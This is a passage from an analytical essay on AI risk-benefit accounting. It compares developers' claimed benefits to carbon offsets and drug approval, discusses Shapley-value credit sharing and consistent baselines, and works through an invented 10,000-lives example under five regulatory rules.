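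John and colleagues also argue that if helping strangers can excuse one wrong, slightly more help should excuse a slightly worse wrong. Repeated enough times, this reasoning would excuse arson. The only way to avoid that conclusion is to draw a sharp line between wrongs that good deeds can excuse and slightly worse ones that they can't. John and colleagues find such a line implausible and conclude that helping strangers never excuses a wrong. But regulators already draw sharp lines when they set upper limits on risk, even though the exact limits may be somewhat arbitrary.

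### What consent, compensation and a public decision would change

Consent would largely settle whether releasing the adviser is fair. If patients know how often it makes mistakes and can choose another source of advice, even people who reject adding up benefits and harms across different people have little reason to object. But the patients can't consent to the drug designer on behalf of the non-users, and requiring consent from all four million would let any one of them block its release.

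Compensating non-users could make deploying the drug designer fairer. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can justify paying Jeb only for the tiny risk he faced, not for the arm he lost. If the developer valued each death at $5 million, it would pay each non-user $50 in advance for the risk, or $200 million in total. If an attack then killed 4,000 people, their families would get nothing more.

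Paying those families $5 million each would cost the same on average and help the people who had suffered a loss. But the developer would owe $20 billion at once, so it would need insurance or a dedicated fund before the release. The payments wouldn't change the total number of lives saved, though they could help the release meet Hansson's requirement of a fair exchange. Compensation works much better for fraud than for death, and after an extinction there would be no one left to compensate.

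A government could decide on the non-users' behalf and set conditions, such as free treatment for them, compulsory insurance, or an initial release only to vetted hospitals. This would take the decision away from the company that profits, but it wouldn't amount to everyone's consent, because a majority can impose a risk on a minority. If the poison threatened only 40,000 people, a million patients could outvote them, so Hansson's demand for a fair exchange would also apply to the voters' choice. Criminals could also use the poison abroad, against people who had no vote.

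## What the cases share, and one claim put to the test

When people argue about who may fairly bear a risk, they assume that somebody has measured the benefit correctly. In most of the cases so far, the people who estimated the benefit wanted the figure to be large and rarely faced consequences for being wrong.

| Case | Who sets the baseline | Who verifies | When credit comes | Netted against harm? | If the benefit fails to appear |
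|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided emissions | The company, under voluntary rules | An outside reviewer, if the company wants one | Each year, or in advance at the sale | No, WBCSD forbids it | The company must recalculate within five years |
| Carbon offsets | Usually the project developer | A firm that the developer pays | After measurement, but against a forecast baseline | Yes, buyers subtract credits from their emissions | Reserves cover carbon lost later, not savings that never existed |
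| AI companies' climate claims | The company | Outside partners review some of Google's methods | Both | No, but Google prints the totals side by side | No set consequence |
| Anthropic's cost-benefit test | Anthropic | Usually nobody has to | Mostly in advance | Weighed in words, with no net figure | No required follow-up |
| OpenAI's risk limit | Nobody, because benefits don't count | Nobody | Never | No | Nothing changes |
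| Drug approval | Researchers, usually with a control group | The FDA | On results, or partly in advance under accelerated approval | Weighed, but listed separately | The FDA can refuse or withdraw the drug |
| Virus research | The applicant | The applicant's institution and a federal review body | In advance | Weighed by judgement | No required follow-up |
| The argument against delaying AI | The author of the model | Nobody | In advance | Yes, in lives or years of life | Nobody can undo the launch |

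Most offsets have no control group, which a drug trial usually has, and rely on a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. This is true even though the checks on offsets look almost as strict on paper as those on drugs, with written methods, outside verifiers and field measurements. When nobody can observe the baseline, it matters much more who writes it, and that is usually the party asking for credit or permission.

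Advance credit is most common where the benefit is furthest in the future. A funder has to decide whether to pay for an experiment before it can prevent a pandemic. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence for the forecast, but neither Anthropic's policy nor the American virus policy sets a standard of evidence for benefits.

The FDA is also the only body in the table that can take something valuable away from a company whose promised benefit doesn't arrive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to review changes in the company's safeguards and safety goals it missed, but doesn't require a review of the benefits it claimed. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not the results of those procedures.

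A benefit claim in a risk-benefit case is closer to an offset than to Google's figure for avoided emissions, because the developer uses it to justify exposing people to danger.

### Where the climate comparison fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so it at least makes sense to subtract one tonne from another. The benefits and risks of AI have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical injuries, damage to public trust and violations of rights among the harms that a developer would have to combine. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate at all.

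Suppose a model saves 100 lives, enables $200 million of fraud and leaks five million medical records. If a life counts as $5 million, the lives saved are worth $500 million. The net benefit is $200 million if each leaked record costs $20, for a total of $100 million, but it becomes a net loss of $200 million if each record costs $100, for a total of $500 million. Whether the model does more good than harm therefore depends on a price that somebody had to make up, and a reader who sees only the net figure won't know that.

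Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public projects, recommends against simply weighting and scoring different kinds of effects, because the weights lack an objective basis.

Mistakes in climate accounts are also easier to correct. A company that discovers its offsets were worthless can buy better ones next year, and the atmosphere will end up in nearly the same state. A developer can't make up for an epidemic in this way, since the people its next model cures won't be the people who died, and after an extinction there would be no next model. If developers took a 1% chance of extinction ten times, there would be almost a 10% chance that nobody survived to enjoy the benefits.

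### Three parties that save the same lives

Suppose an AI developer designs a drug, a manufacturer tests and produces it, and a health service delivers it. Together they save 10,000 lives. If any one had dropped out, they would have saved nobody. Each can therefore truthfully say that its action made a difference of 10,000 lives, although the three claims add up to 30,000.

Nobody has lied or miscalculated. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, describes a debater who won by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority each made the difference between winning and losing, although there was only one victory.

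A government that added the three claims together would overcount the lives saved by 20,000. If it also let each party use its claim to excuse deaths elsewhere, the three could together excuse up to 30,000 deaths by saving 10,000 people.

When making a single decision, by contrast, a developer should count all the lives that depend on its choice. Suppose the manufacturer and the health service have already committed, and going ahead would save 10,000 people, but the developer's part would cause 6,000 deaths. If the developer credited itself with only a third of the lives saved, 3,333, it would pull out, and 4,000 more people would die than if it had gone ahead.

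This reasoning works only because the other two have already decided. If all three are still deciding, and each one's part would cause 6,000 deaths, each could use it to approve its own part. Together they would cause 18,000 deaths to save 10,000 people. A regulator with three such applications should therefore judge them as one plan.

Dividing the credit equally can also make a party look useful when it isn't. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which four people can rescue 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could join them as a fifth, though they don't need you, or save ten other people on your own. A fifth of 100 is 20, so someone who counts shares will join the others and let the ten die. A developer makes the same mistake if it takes a share of the credit for a cure that its rivals would have delivered without it.

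#### What the Shapley value offers

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing the result of joint work:

Shapley value = the average amount by which a party raises the total when it joins, over every order in which the parties could join

The developer, the manufacturer and the health service could join in six orders. No lives are saved until all three have joined, so whichever joins last raises the total from zero to 10,000. The developer joins last in two of the six orders, which gives it 2/6 of 10,000, or about 3,333 lives. The other two get the same, and the shares add up to 10,000.

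If a rival developer could have designed the same drug, neither developer is necessary any longer, so each made a difference of zero. The Shapley value still gives each developer 833 lives, because one of them had to design the drug, and it gives each of the other two parties 4,167. A developer raises the total only if it joins after the manufacturer and the health service but before its rival, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders.

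*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) applies the rule to harm as well. If ten people each publish a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first copy does all the damage, each can say they made no difference because the other nine would have published it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the harm. This is a useful correction to marginal risk, which can leave nobody responsible for the harm a whole industry causes.

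Sempere would also use the rule to make decisions. In one example, Alice and Bob can each fund a project worth 10, or combine their money on a project worth 15. Each would make a difference of 15 to the joint project, so if they chose by that measure they would pick it and produce 15 in total. Their Shapley values for the joint project are only 7.5 each, so if they chose by Shapley value they would fund the separate projects and produce 20. But if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice does more good by completing it, and choosing by Shapley value would lead her to fund the separate project instead.

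The shares also depend on what counts as one party. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in a government programme. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. A developer could exploit this by splitting itself into three subsidiaries, each necessary to the drug, which would raise its share of the 10,000 lives from 3,333 to 6,000.

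Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a more basic difficulty, that the calculation requires knowing what every possible combination of parties would have achieved. They discuss campaigns to end harmful customs, where success may depend on persuading some unknown number of people. Three parties have eight possible combinations, counting the empty one, but 20 have more than a million. The rule is therefore most practical for dividing credit in annual reports among a few parties whose roles everyone understands.

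### Why risk and benefit need the same baseline

Developers often measure risk against what their rivals have already released. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. They remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers don't consistently state whether they are comparing a model with a world before modern AI or with the AI already available.

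Either baseline can be reasonable. An invented model shows how much a developer can gain by mixing the two:

| What the developer compares the model with | Lives saved | Deaths caused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without such AI | 2,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 |
| A world with rivals' models | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| Benefits against no AI, risks against rivals' models | 2,000 | 300 | +1,700 |

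If the developer takes the benefits and the deaths from the same row, the model does more harm than good, whichever row is used. It passes only if the developer takes the benefits from the first row and the deaths from the second.

If a rival's model makes the developer's added risk small, it will often make the added benefit small too, but not necessarily by the same proportion. Williams and colleagues explain that some risks, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. If a new model attracts people who had never used a chatbot, a rival's existence doesn't make its mistakes less harmful to them. Criminals might also combine two models to do something that neither could do alone. The developer therefore has to estimate the added risk and the added benefit separately, comparing both with the same scenario in which it doesn't deploy.

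HM Treasury calls that world "business as usual" and stresses that things still happen in it, because people and organisations go on pursuing their aims. It also tells officials to show the full costs and benefits of each option, and not to set business as usual to zero. Under that rule, if rivals' models already caused 9,000 deaths, the developer in the table would have to report a rise from 9,000 to 9,300. A reader who saw only the extra 300 wouldn't know about the existing 9,000.

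### A claim of 10,000 lives

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to everyone and claims that it will save 10,000 lives through faster drug discovery. The developer expects the model to bring a treatment forward by five years, and the treatment would save 2,000 people a year.

Every figure in this example is invented. Releasing the model generally, rather than only to vetted laboratories, adds a one-in-1,000 chance that criminals will use it to start an epidemic that kills 30,000 people. That comes to 30 expected deaths.

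| Test | Assumption | Lives still credited to a general release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim | The treatment arrives five years sooner and saves 2,000 people a year | 10,000 |
| Baseline | Existing and rival models would bring it forward by three of the five years | 4,000 |
| Safer alternative | Vetted laboratories would achieve 18 months of the remaining two years | 1,000 |
| Probability | The treatment has a 10% chance of working | 100 |
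| Timing | The benefit arrives in ten years, and each year's wait reduces its value by 2% | 82 |
| Verification | Similar forecasts have turned out to be twice the real benefit | 41 |
| Who bears the risk | Patients get the benefit, while everyone faces the epidemic | 41, shown beside 30 expected deaths |

Adjusting for the *baseline* removes the most lives from the count, because 6,000 of the 10,000 would have been saved anyway. HM Treasury calls such outcomes "deadweight". The three-year figure is a guess about rivals, so the developer should have to use the same guess when it estimates the risk.

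Under the *safer alternative* test, most of the remaining benefit is credited to a different plan. After all the other tests, access for vetted laboratories would still be credited with 123 lives, three times as many as the extra step of releasing the model to everyone. British officials would normally have to consider such a plan, because HM Treasury says a shortlist should typically include a less ambitious option with lower costs or risks. A developer could challenge the 18 months by showing that many good laboratories would fail the vetting.

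The *probability* covers everything that has to go right between a promising molecule and a healthier patient. If a release has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, it will probably save none, even though the expected number saved is 100.

*Timing* is the most debatable test. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* recommends reducing the value of later costs and benefits so that officials can compare them with earlier ones. Some people reject discounting for lives, since a death in ten years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. They would keep the figure at 100, but they should still allow for the chance that another treatment arrives first, unless the baseline already includes it.

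For *verification*, the example assumes that someone has compared developers' earlier forecasts with the results, but AI developers have no such record for cures. If their forecasts were as unreliable as carbon credits, fewer than 16% of which were real, the expected number of lives saved would fall to 13, below the expected number of deaths.

The last test doesn't change the figure because it concerns who gains and who loses. Anyone who judges a release by the total number of lives saved would accept one that saves 41 people and leads to 30 deaths. Someone who thinks each person needs a fair return for the risk would ask what the non-patients get.

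Under more generous assumptions, a general release would be credited with 1,200 lives, which is 29 times as many as in the table but still only an eighth of the claim. These assumptions are that existing models would bring the treatment forward by only one year, vetted laboratories would achieve half of the rest, the treatment had a 30% chance of working, and the forecast needed no reduction for delay or optimism. With this much room for disagreement, it is more important to know which assumptions were used than to know the final number.

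### What stricter and looser rules would allow

A regulator could treat the example in at least five ways, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

| Rule | Benefit counted | Verdict on a general release |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected value | 100 lives | Allow |
| Discounted credit | 41 lives | Allow, narrowly |
| Separate disclosure without netting | 41 lives, beside 30 deaths | A named official decides |
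| Credit on results | None yet | Refuse for now |
| No credit above a risk limit | None, because the risk exceeds the limit | Refuse until the risk falls |

**Full expected value** makes no allowance for delay or exaggeration. A regulator using it would never reject a valuable release just because the benefit is uncertain, but developers would gain from making optimistic forecasts. Accepting the developer's original figure of 10,000 lives, for example, would justify up to a one-in-three chance of the epidemic.

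**Discounted credit** reduces the forecast benefit to account for delay and likely exaggeration. In the example, the release passes if at least 37% of the forecast benefit proves real. But without a record of past forecasts, the regulator has to invent the size of the reduction. Developers who expect the regulator to halve their figures may also double them first, which leaves honest forecasters worse off.

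**Separate disclosure without netting** would stop the developer from reporting only the net figure of 11 lives saved. The official would see both figures, learn who belongs to each group and have to defend the choice. This method is slower and gives the official no rule for deciding. An official who wants to approve the release could still privately subtract one figure from the other.

**Credit on results** would still let vetted laboratories use the model if that were safe enough without counting any benefits, and their work might show how much the model speeds up research. But if the treatment works, permanently withholding the model from everyone else would delay the treatment by six months and lead to 1,000 more deaths. The vetted laboratories' results alone also couldn't show the regulator what other people would have achieved. The regulator could let a random sample of the remaining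 laboratories try the model under supervision, which would expose fewer people to the risk than a general release.

**No credit above a risk limit** works like the fixed limit in a safety case. Suppose the limit for an epidemic of this size is one in 10,000. The risk from the developer's model is ten times that, so the regulator would refuse a general release even if it were certain to save all 10,000 people. That is a very large loss to accept in order to avoid 30 expected deaths. The argument for accepting it is that the developer may have badly underestimated the risk, and nobody could reverse the epidemic.

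A limit also gives developers a reason to argue about the risk estimate. A developer that put its risk at one in 11,000 would pass, although such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The European Union's code of practice therefore asks developers to leave a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues say developers' frameworks often omit it. For any risk below the limit, the regulator would still have to choose one of the other four rules.
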